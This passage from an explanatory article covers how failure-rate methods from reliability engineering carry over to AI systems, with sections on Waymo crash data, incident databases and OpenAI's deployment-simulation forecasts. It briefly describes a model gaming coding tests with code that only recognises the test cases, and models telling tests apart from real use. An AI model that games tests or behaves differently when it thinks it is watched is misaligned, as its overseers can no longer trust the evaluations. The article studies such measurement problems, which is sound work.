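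Converting fault density to a failure rate was also unreliable in the two systems they studied in most detail. A tactical training system had 1.6 faults per 1,000 lines and failed 0.18 times an hour in operation. The nuclear emergency system had slightly more faults, 2.0 per 1,000 lines, but failed only 0.007 times an hour. The ratio of failures per hour to faults per line was 112 for the first and 3.5 for the second.

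The one trial on a new project used a maintenance scheduling system for the Air Force with 16,000 lines of Fortran. The predictions were within 20 per cent of what happened, which the foreword calls encouraging, though it adds that the techniques are "by no means validated". Testing produced 71 problem reports, or 4.4 per 1,000 lines if each report was a separate fault. The plain average for production systems, 3.6, is only about 20 per cent below that, so the trial does not show that the other factors improved the prediction.

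Rome's work is still used in commercial software. According to PTC's *General Software Model*, a help page for a reliability prediction tool, users can calculate a program's failure rate with an equation from the laboratory's 1993 engineering toolkit. Its inputs include the fault density, the processor's speed and a "fault exposure ratio", which describes how readily faults cause failures as the program runs and has a default of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷. In the standard form of this equation, the failure rate at the start of testing is the product of these three inputs, with the fault density expressed per machine instruction. With 9.4 faults per 1,000 lines, five machine instructions per line and a processor that executes a million instructions a second, the result is 2.8 failures an hour. With a billion instructions a second, a common speed today, it is a failure every 1.3 seconds. A faster processor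 runs through a program's inputs sooner if it is always busy, but a logic solver that checks a tank's level ten times a second does not encounter high levels more often because its chip is faster.

### Grading the development instead

IEC 61508 avoids the problem by not requiring a software failure rate. It lists techniques for specifying, designing and testing software, and recommends them more strongly as the SIL rises. For example, tests that cover every branch of the code are "recommended" at SIL 1 and 2 and "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4. The label "SIL 3 software" therefore means that the developers used the methods for SIL 3, not that anyone has shown the software to fail less than once in 1,000 demands.

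The Rome data are too confounded to show whether careful methods produce better software, though it is reasonable to expect that they do. The standard also contains no measurements showing that each step up in method reduces failures by a factor of ten, as each step up in SIL requires.

The standard also lets engineers cite earlier use as evidence. They have to show that the software is the same version, that the old conditions of use were close enough to the new ones, and that somebody would have noticed and recorded any failure. An annex on statistical evidence adds that the past demands must follow the same distribution as the future ones (the same operational profile) and be independent of each other.

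Under these conditions, if a program has met n demands without failing, the 95 per cent upper limit on its PFD is about 3/n. Showing that the PFD is below 0.01 therefore takes about 300 demands without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.001 takes about 3,000. The tank's high-level function receives one demand in ten years, so 3,000 demands would take 30,000 tank-years with the same version of the program. A manufacturer with thousands of installations might accumulate that much operation, but probably not before it releases an update. Simulating the demands is quicker, provided that the engineers know the operational profile well enough to reproduce it.

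Nuclear regulators have run into the same shortage of data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had average failure figures for valves and pumps, and wanted figures for digital protection systems, which shut a reactor down in an emergency. Operating records could not supply these directly, because protection systems rarely have to act and their software differs between designs. The commission asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to review the available methods, and the laboratory published its findings in 2013 as NUREG/CR-7044.

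Brookhaven developed two methods further. One was statistical testing, in which analysts draw simulated accidents from a plant's risk model so that the tests resemble real demands. The other was a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. Experts judge how well the developers did their work, and the network converts those judgements into an estimated number of remaining faults and then into a probability of failure. This resembles the Rome laboratory's attempt, with expert opinion in place of regression. The method makes its uncertainty explicit, but its final step, from faults to failures, has the same problem as the ratio of 10.6.

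Wagner and Fischer make a similar distinction. They consider data from similar projects useful for planning, before a program has any failures of its own. Once testing begins, they consider the program's own failures the statistically better basis, because these come from the population that the engineer wants to know about.

### Ariane 5's first flight

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The fault was in the software of its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and motion. The developers had reused that software from Ariane 4, where it had worked without trouble.

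One part of the program aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while after lift-off, so that the crew would not have to restart the alignment if the countdown was interrupted late. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the developers left it in. The program converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The developers had protected some conversions against values that were too large, but not this one, partly to save computing time. They had reasoned, correctly, that the value could never get that high on Ariane 4.

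Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so a value calculated from that speed exceeded the program's limit, and the program shut down the inertial reference unit. The backup unit ran the same program and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

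The false assumption was that an Ariane 5 flight was one more draw from the population of flights behind the program's record. The reference class matched in everything a parts list would show, including the code, but the operational profile was different. The probability of this failure was zero on Ariane 4's trajectories and one on Ariane 5's planned trajectory, so every Ariane 5 flight planned that way with that program would have ended the same way. More clean Ariane 4 flights would not have helped, and neither would multiplying by an environment factor, as is done for hardware, because the estimate would have stayed at zero.

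McCall and colleagues had already warned nine years earlier that code moved into a new application cannot be expected to keep its established reliability "without analysis", because its requirements and interfaces change. They had also looked for an effect of reuse on fault density in their own data and found no relationship they could put in the formula.

Aviation regulators deal with the problem by refusing to approve software by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US aviation authority certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the engineers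 had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

Ariane 5 fits that pattern, since the program did what its developers had intended for Ariane 4. An engineer who wants to rely on a program's record from an earlier use can compare each input's range in that use with its range in the new one. For Ariane 5, comparing the horizontal velocities of the two rockets in their first 40 seconds would have shown that the old record did not apply.

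## What records of AI failures exist, and why they do not yet give a rate

The data sheet for a shutdown valve is useful to an engineer at another plant because the companies behind it met six requirements when they collected the data:

| What an entry needs | Shutdown valve |
|---|---|
| A defined item | One class of valve, with a drawing of what belongs to it |
| An agreed definition of failure | Critical failure to close on demand |
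| Counted exposure | 40 million hours |
| Many like items | About 1,500 valves |
| Known conditions | An inventory record for every valve |
| An item that stays the same while data accrue | The same valves for about three years |

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual calculations of mean time between failures are insufficient for AI. A neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with further training or a new release. The lack of such parts rules out a handbook like MIL-HDBK-217, which adds up component failure rates, but not one like OREDA, because companies can count a system's failures without knowing how it works inside. Changing behaviour is a problem for both kinds.

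### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harmful events involving AI, mostly from media reports. Its entry numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The editors added 148 of those entries between May and July, compared with Atherton's count of 108 between November and January. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which software compiles from news articles, is more than ten times as large.

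Neither collection records how much people used the AI systems, so neither gives a rate. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. Incidents per use would have fallen by a quarter each year if the use of AI doubled annually, but risen by a quarter each year if use grew by only 20 per cent annually. The growth figure can also change because the editors keep adding incidents from past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

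The counts also depend on where the editors look. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated media around its election and then worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The database also depends on which events journalists choose to cover. At least six of the new entries concern driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Most of the six are not ordinary crashes but unusual events, such as a car reportedly blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives a total of 797 crashes in Waymo's federal reports for a six-month period. The database therefore contains only a tiny, unrepresentative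 share of the events that Waymo must report by law.

Many entries are not failures in OREDA's sense, which is the loss of an item's ability to perform its function. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* tags 51 per cent of the AI Incident Database's incidents as intentionally caused, and the systems' most common purpose is making deepfake videos. A deepfake program that produces a convincing video for a fraudster has worked as designed. The tags are uncertain because a language model assigns them from the raw reports.

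OECD's definition is wider still, because it includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not. One entry from September 2026 is a warning about AI by China's security minister. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development on 12 September, the monitor's software created two entries, apparently for the same announcement. The total is also unstable, at about 17,629 when the newest entry was dated 14 September but about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September.

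The collections are still useful to a safety engineer, who can search them for ways a system could cause harm that nobody on the project had thought of. A single well-described event is enough for this.

### Benchmarks and attack tests

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks for AI models, has the denominator that the incident databases lack. So does a red-team test, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. If 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the model's failure rate on those attacks is 2 per cent.

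To convert this into a failure rate in use, an engineer has to know how often people make such attacks, which is part of the operational profile. If one request in 10,000 is an attack of this kind, two attacks succeed per million requests. If one request in 100 is, 200 succeed. Attackers can also try more than once. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is 18 per cent in ten tries and 87 per cent in a hundred.

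Oven tests of electronic parts also differ from normal use, but reliability engineers have a formula for converting the results, though the answer depends heavily on the activation energy. AI testers have no established equivalent. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. They leave validated methods for converting laboratory results into real-world risk to future research.

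A test's failure rate can also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Suppose a model attempts 100 programming tasks. It solves 60, fails 10 and cheats on the other 30, for example by writing code that only recognises the test cases. Its failure rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 10 per cent if it counts as success, and about 14 per cent if the testers leave those attempts out.

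For a safety case, cheating on a test should normally count as a failure, because a customer who asks for working software does not want software that only passes the test. A benchmark's designers may reasonably score cheating differently if they want to know what the model is capable of. OREDA has to settle the same kind of question when a valve closes too slowly, and does so using severity classes that all its members share.

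Test conditions can affect the failure rate as much as the definition of failure does. Testers run a model inside a harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model and passes on its answers. The same model might fail on 40 per cent of a set of puzzles with a standard harness, but on only 1 per cent with a harness that also keeps notes of the model's earlier attempts.

The standard harness is better for comparing models from different makers. A company that wants to know how often a model will fail in its product needs to test the model with its own harness.

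### Failure rates from actual use

Developers' studies of their own traffic come closest to a field failure rate for language models. In one study, OpenAI had five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Another language model checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI compared the results with its best estimates of how often each model misbehaved in use by actual customers. Those estimates came from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

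OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method for forecasting a model's misbehaviour before its release. It compares forecast and production rates on scales marked from 1 to 100 per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply, and concludes that forecasts based on public conversations are still informative about production rates. Critics of MIL-HDBK-217 had to collect this kind of comparison between predictions and field results themselves.

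The study names the models, lists kinds of failure and counts exposure, but the exposure is small for rare failures. One event in 100,000 replies is a rate of 0.001 per cent. OpenAI notes that the true rate must be about 0.003 per cent for a sample of that size to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one event. This is the same 3/n rule that applies to failure-free demands on software. A kind of misbehaviour with a true rate of 0.001 per cent would be missing from such a sample more than a third of the time, but would happen 1,000 times a day in a service that gives 100 million replies a day.

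The production estimates have the same limitation. If 200,000 conversations contain two cases of some misbehaviour, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.0036 per cent, so the upper end is about 30 times the lower. Developers could narrow the interval by examining more conversations, since popular services have far more than 200,000.

A larger sample would not correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 and the true failure rate is 0.001 per cent, a sample of 100,000 replies will produce about ten false alarms and contain about one real failure. People can remove most false alarms by checking the flagged replies, but to find the failures the judge missed, they would have to read many of the replies it passed.

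A rate of misbehaviour also differs from a rate of harm. The record of a conversation may show that a model recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, but not whether anybody took it. The gap is wider for agents, models that use tools to act on other computer systems. To replay an agent's work, the tester must simulate what each tool would have returned, and OpenAI's paper calls the realism of this simulation a central challenge.

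Researchers outside OpenAI can make forecasts of this kind from public conversations, but they cannot check their accuracy because only OpenAI can compare the forecasts with its production logs. OREDA's raw data are also private, but its handbook gives pooled failure counts and hours in service. A comparable pool for language models would need several developers to use the same 19 definitions or another agreed list.

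### Driverless cars

Touzet and colleagues name the lack of historical data as one reason the effects of AI are so uncertain, but such data now exist for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. The company publishes its mileage and identifies the federal crash reports it uses, so other researchers can repeat its calculations.

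The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile. The last row below shows the underlying rates, from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The other rows are Waymo's own figures up to June 2026. All rates are per million miles.

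| What counts as a crash | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Damage or injury that people would normally report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's rate for serious injuries appears to be based on only three crashes. The 95 per cent interval for three events in 271.3 million miles is about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, and even the upper end is less than a sixth of the human rate. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance.

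Comparing these cars with human drivers takes a lot of work because the two sets of records use different definitions. Until the reporting rules changed in 2025, companies had to report incidents as minor as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a car park. IIHS took several companies' reports and removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes. Of the remaining 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, it judged that a person would probably have reported only 22 per cent to the police.

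Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32 per cent that never reach the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would show a reduction of 74 per cent instead of 82. The conclusion that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes therefore doesn't depend on the correction.

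Empty cars also affect the comparison. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one. This probably explains little of the difference, because crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deploys are also 82 per cent less frequent, and they depend much less on who is in the car.

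Infobae also reports the criticism that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. A new car with automatic emergency braking and an attentive driver would be harder to beat. This matters when judging whether Waymo's software is better than a good driver, but a safety case that needs an absolute rate can use the 0.67 figure without comparing it to human drivers.

Waymo's record can even go through OREDA's estimator, with cities in place of sites. The published rates imply these numbers of injury crashes:

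| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

The estimator gives Waymo a mean of 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, with a standard deviation between cities of 0.09 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.54 to 0.83. If the cities had identical underlying rates, chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed nearly one time in five. The upper limit of the interval is about one and a half times the lower, whereas for the three-site valves it was more than 100 times the lower. These figures make a better data sheet for Waymo's injury crashes on the streets of similar cities than many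 of the data sheets for valves.

The estimate applies only to areas like these five. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. In April 2026, a Waymo car reportedly drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a waterway. San Antonio is not one of the five areas, and records that include few flooded roads would provide little evidence of how the software handles them.

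An injury crash is also only one kind of failure. Waymo's figure leaves out the flooded car and the blocked ambulance unless somebody was hurt in a collision. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Infobae that aggregate dashboards can play down such unusual cases. The figure also includes crashes that no driving software could have prevented, because Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of who was at fault. Nearly half of them were front-to-rear collisions, in which either car may have run into the other.

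Waymo's record cannot be applied to other makers. After removing the reports that did not qualify, IIHS had 50 crashes involving cars from Cruise, a former competitor, and 10 involving cars from Zoox, another robotaxi company. It could not calculate a rate for either because companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. Zoox's 10 crashes would be a rate of 2 per million miles if its cars had driven 5 million miles, but 0.2 per million if they had driven 50 million.

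Without rates for other makers, nobody can estimate how much makers differ. OREDA's formula for the variance between sites needs at least two sites, and with a single maker it gives zero divided by zero. Engineers at a new company who used Waymo's 0.67 would be assuming that their own cameras, software, maps and choice of streets make no difference. That assumption would have been badly wrong for the nine SINCGARS radios.

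### Models that change before the data arrive

A new AI model can overtake the leading one before anyone has collected much data on the older model. If the lead changed every seven weeks, it would change about 22 times during one three-year phase of OREDA's data collection. It would change even more times in the years it took MIL-HDBK-217 to add failure-rate models for new electronic parts.

Some customers keep using a model long after it has lost the lead. A popular model also accumulates exposure much faster than a valve does. If a service handles 10 million conversations a day, three days without a certain kind of failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below one in 10 million. Seven weeks would therefore be plenty for failures that somebody can recognise in the conversation itself, but too short for harm that takes months to appear, such as a security hole in a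 program that the model wrote.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many companies build products on a model that another company maintains. The supplier may update the model without notice, and evidence about the old version then no longer applies. A company that reaches the model over the internet cannot inspect it as a plant can inspect a valve, so it may notice the change only when its product behaves differently.

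Waymo's record has this problem too, because its cumulative rate combines all the software versions that drove the 271.3 million miles. Up to March 2026, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. The figures to June add 50.7 million miles and about 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles for the latest quarter. The software may have improved, but chance could also explain a difference of this size.

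A cumulative rate changes slowly when performance gets worse. If a faulty update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes for a whole quarter, the cumulative figure would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.78. Someone who relies on the record should therefore look at each quarter or software version separately, but this leaves far fewer crashes to estimate from, and almost none for serious injuries, which occurred in only three crashes in all.

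### Copies of one model

Waymo operates about 4,000 cars, and a popular language model may run many thousands of copies at once. Each group resembles the many similar items that a handbook needs, but its members share the same software and therefore the same systematic failures. In April 2026, Waymo cars reportedly drove into closed freeway construction zones in both Arizona and California. Cars that run the same software and misread the same kind of closure have probably failed for the same reason.

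More copies do provide more information about the model they share, because they meet more of the situations that occur in use. They provide much less information about the next model. Suppose an engineer averages the failure rates of m past models, each with an exposure of t, to predict the rate of a new one. The variance of that average is

σ²/m + λ/(mt),

where λ is the average failure rate and σ² measures how much the models really differ. More conversations with the same models increase t and shrink only the λ/(mt) part. The σ²/m part shrinks only when there are more models. In OREDA's terms, all the copies of one model are a single site. OpenAI's study covered five models, so for predicting the rate of a sixth, it amounts to five sites however many conversations the company examines. Even five may be generous, because one company trained them all and presumably carried over many of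 the same methods.

Shared faults also weaken designs in which one copy of a model checks another. Language models generate text partly at random, so one copy may succeed on a request where the other fails, but their failures are still not independent. If p(x) is the probability that a copy fails on request x, the probability that both fail is the average of p(x)² over all requests. This is never smaller than the square of the average p(x), which would be the probability if the failures were independent.

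Suppose that on one request in a hundred, a model fails a tenth of the time, and that it never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Two copies given the same request both fail on 0.01 × 0.1², or one request in 10,000. That is 100 times as often as if they failed independently, when both would fail on one request in a million.

In OpenAI's study, for example, the judge was based on GPT-5 Thinking, which was also one of the five models under test. If GPT-5 Thinking misclassifies a certain kind of harmful reply as harmless, it is more likely to write such replies, and the judge is more likely to pass them. The measured failure rate for that model would then be too low, and a larger sample of conversations would not correct the error.

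## Putting numbers in AI safety cases without a handbook

An engineer who needs a failure rate for an AI system can't yet look one up. They can instead test the system itself, add up its error rates on small groups of inputs, have experts fill in a model of how harm would happen, or extrapolate from an evaluation to a whole deployment.

### Testing the system itself

Suppose a chemical plant uses a language model to screen maintenance requests and flag any that would disable a safety function. A failure is a dangerous request that the model lets through, so the safety case needs a probability of failure on demand, p. The 3/n rule for failure-free software demands applies here too. If p is the same for every dangerous request and the failures are independent, the model catches n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, and the rule gives the p at which that probability is 5 per cent:

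(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 95 per cent confidence, a claim of 0.001 takes about 3,000 dangerous requests if the model misses none, 4,700 if it misses one and 6,300 if it misses two.

A plant that receives ten dangerous requests a year would need 300 years to collect 3,000, so its engineers would have to write most of the test requests themselves. The limit would apply only to requests like the ones they wrote. If reviewers recognise only half of the misses, n requests with no recorded misses support a limit no lower than 6/n.

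A language model's replies vary at random, so testing only one reply to each request can miss failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely next word at every step, it gave harmful replies to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it wrote 10,000 replies to each request with the usual randomness, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Testers should therefore use the settings that customers use. One random reply to each of 3,000 requests gives a fair estimate of the average failure probability, but replies written by always choosing the most likely word may not.

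### Adding what engineers already know

The 3/n rule requires a great deal of failure-free testing when failures are rare. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) wanted to take into account the evidence that engineers have before the road test.

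An ordinary Bayesian update, like the one for the plant's valves, needs a complete prior distribution. With few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which engineers can rarely justify. Zhao and colleagues' method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs much less prior information. The engineers state how confident they are (θ) that the car already meets a goal (ε), and set a lower limit on any car's death rate. They then use whichever prior fits these statements and gives the lowest confidence after the test.

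When the test produces no deaths, the most pessimistic prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above p, the rate that the engineers want to claim. A true rate just above p makes the claim false while keeping a clean record as likely as possible. For 95 per cent confidence, the miles needed are

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

With p at the human rate and a goal 100 times lower, this gives:

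| Confidence before the test (θ) | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The 3/n rule requires about as much driving as an engineer would need when starting from even odds. An engineer whose starting confidence, θ, is 95 per cent has the required confidence before the car has driven a mile, so the safety claim depends on whether θ is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulations, or on formal checks of simple backup systems that work without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They say that justifying a high enough θ for driverless cars is still an unsolved problem.

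The method is easier to use for modest claims. If the plant's engineers are 90 per cent confident that their screening model misses no more than one dangerous request in 10,000, they need about 830 trials without a miss to claim a miss rate of 0.001, instead of 3,000.

A single death changes the calculation a great deal. A company with 90 per cent prior confidence would then need 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. Under the most pessimistic prior, a good car now has the lowest death rate allowed, a floor that Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe. With a floor of one death in 10¹² miles, the company would need only 2.2 billion miles. No test fleet could distinguish the two floors, yet the choice between them changes the required mileage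 by 1.7 billion miles.

These calculations also assume that the car stays the same. Zhao and colleagues tried to allow for updates by using models that extrapolate a trend across versions. They fitted the models to 528 disengagements (cases where a human driver took over) from 51 months of Waymo's tests. Their best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. But they warn against using such a forecast for safety claims, because the latest update may have broken the trend and the model would not show this until the next failure.

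A safety case can instead treat the old version's record as prior evidence about the new one. Suppose a company was 95 per cent sure that the old version met the goal, and is 80 per cent sure that the update made nothing worse. If it takes no credit for the other 20 per cent, θ, its confidence that the new version meets the goal, falls to 0.76, and the new version must itself drive 166 million miles without a death. At Waymo's recent pace of about 51 million miles a quarter, that would take about ten months, and the company would probably update the software again before then.

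### Adding up error rates over groups of inputs

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Dong, Huang and colleagues, describes one source for the prior confidence. The method, developed mainly at the University of Liverpool, is for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. It combines the operational profile with evidence on robustness, meaning how often a small change to an input makes the classifier give a wrong answer.

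The engineer divides the possible inputs into small cells within which every input should get the same answer. The next steps are to estimate how often real use falls in each cell and to test what share of the cell the classifier gets wrong. The probability of misclassifying a random input is then

pmi = Σ (probability of the cell in use × share of the cell misclassified).

Suppose a camera watches the storage tank's level gauge and a classifier reads each image as "high" or "normal". With three very large cells, the sum might be:

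| Condition | Share of images | Share misread | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Dusk | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.00045 |
| Fog | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00100 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.00154 |

At a site with fog in 3 per cent of the images and correspondingly less daylight, the total would be 0.0035. An engineer can make this correction without testing the classifier again, as long as the fog at the two sites is similar.

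Real cells have to be far smaller, and there are too many to examine them all. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 values, so even dividing each value into just light and dark gives 2^10,000 cells. The engineer can examine only a sample, mostly near images that somebody has already collected, so the sum leaves out, for example, a kind of fog that nobody photographed.

The result also applies to one image, whereas the safety case needs the probability that the whole function fails. If the camera takes ten images a second, one misread image may do no harm, but fog that spoils one image will probably spoil the next thousand too. Dong and colleagues instead start with an acceptable risk for the whole system and use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to divide it into a requirement for each component. They tried this on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground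 vehicle, and say there are no definitive answers yet on how to set the requirements.

### Risk models that experts fill in

There are no trials to count for a harm that nobody has yet observed. A scenario risk model instead divides the path to the harm into steps and assigns a number to each.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted their version from methods used in nuclear power and spaceflight. Assessors start from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, list the hazards that could follow, and trace each one to its effects on society. They place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, typically a factor of ten wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the bands into a report card. Touzet and colleagues review techniques for more exact estimates.

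Suppose an assessor wants to know how many successful attacks on plant control systems a language model will make possible each year:

| Step | Best estimate | Range | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who ask the model for help in a year | 100 | 10 to 1,000 | Experts on computer crime |
| Chance that the model helps despite its safeguards | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.04 | Attack tests on the model |
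| Chance that the help turns a failed attack into a successful one | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 | Experts on control systems |

Multiplying the best estimates gives 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years. The assessor can get a range by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each step and multiplies the values, repeating this thousands of times. If each range covers nine cases in ten and the errors are independent and lognormal, the result lies between 0.0007 and 0.56 attacks a year. If all three estimates are wrong in the same direction, it could lie between 0.0001 and 4. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates of AI risk for tending to overlook such dependencies.

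Only one of the three numbers, the 0.02, comes from the AI system. Testing the model until that number was exact would narrow the uncertainty in the result from a factor of 28 in either direction to a factor of 26. The US nuclear regulator's risk models also multiply numbers for each step, but they can use failure counts from thousands of valves and pumps.

Touzet and colleagues recommend structured interviews and calibration of the experts, which usually means checking their judgement on questions with known answers. Calibration can reveal that an expert is overconfident, but it can't show that the expert is right about a kind of attack that has never happened.

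### From a small evaluation to a large deployment

The requests most likely to make a language model fail may be so rare that none appears in an evaluation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how likely those requests are to cause a failure.

They first estimate, for each of up to 1,000 test requests, the probability that the model produces a particular harmful output. They then take the ten highest probabilities, transform them as extreme value theory suggests, and fit a straight line to the results. In effect, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of requests.

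Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, it reaches −6.1 and then −4.1, so the worst request in 100,000 should succeed about one time in 60. If the second measurement had been three in 10,000, the forecast would have been one in 16. A moderate error in a few test requests can therefore grow considerably in the forecast.

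Jones and colleagues checked forecasts from 900 requests against what happened with 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. For the worst request, 72 per cent of the forecasts across all their settings were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low. The test and "deployment" requests came from the same generator, so the experiment did not test what happens when real users ask for different things or attackers adapt.

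Estimating such small probabilities by brute force takes many replies. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more readily, and then correct for the alteration by weighting each reply:

probability of harm ≈ (1/k) × Σ (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the altered copy),

where the sum runs over the harmful replies among k samples. If a harmful reply has a probability of one in 10,000 under the real model and one in ten under the copy, 500 samples will contain about 50 such replies, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. The same 500 samples from the real model would probably contain none.

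In their tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. The estimate will tend to be too low if the real model can fail in a way that the altered copy rarely reproduces. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one wording is of little use in predicting the figure for another.

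### Forecasts that OpenAI checked against real use

OpenAI's main forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used the same method as its WildChat test, but started from customers' recent conversations with an older model. The new model wrote the next reply in each conversation, and the forecast was the share of these replies that a grading model marked as misbehaviour.

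Starting from real conversations has an advantage because models can often recognise conventional tests. When OpenAI asked a model to tell tests from real use, the model labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conventional test runs as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the forecasts before they looked at the results. These are six of the kinds, in cases per 100,000 replies:

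| Kind of misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
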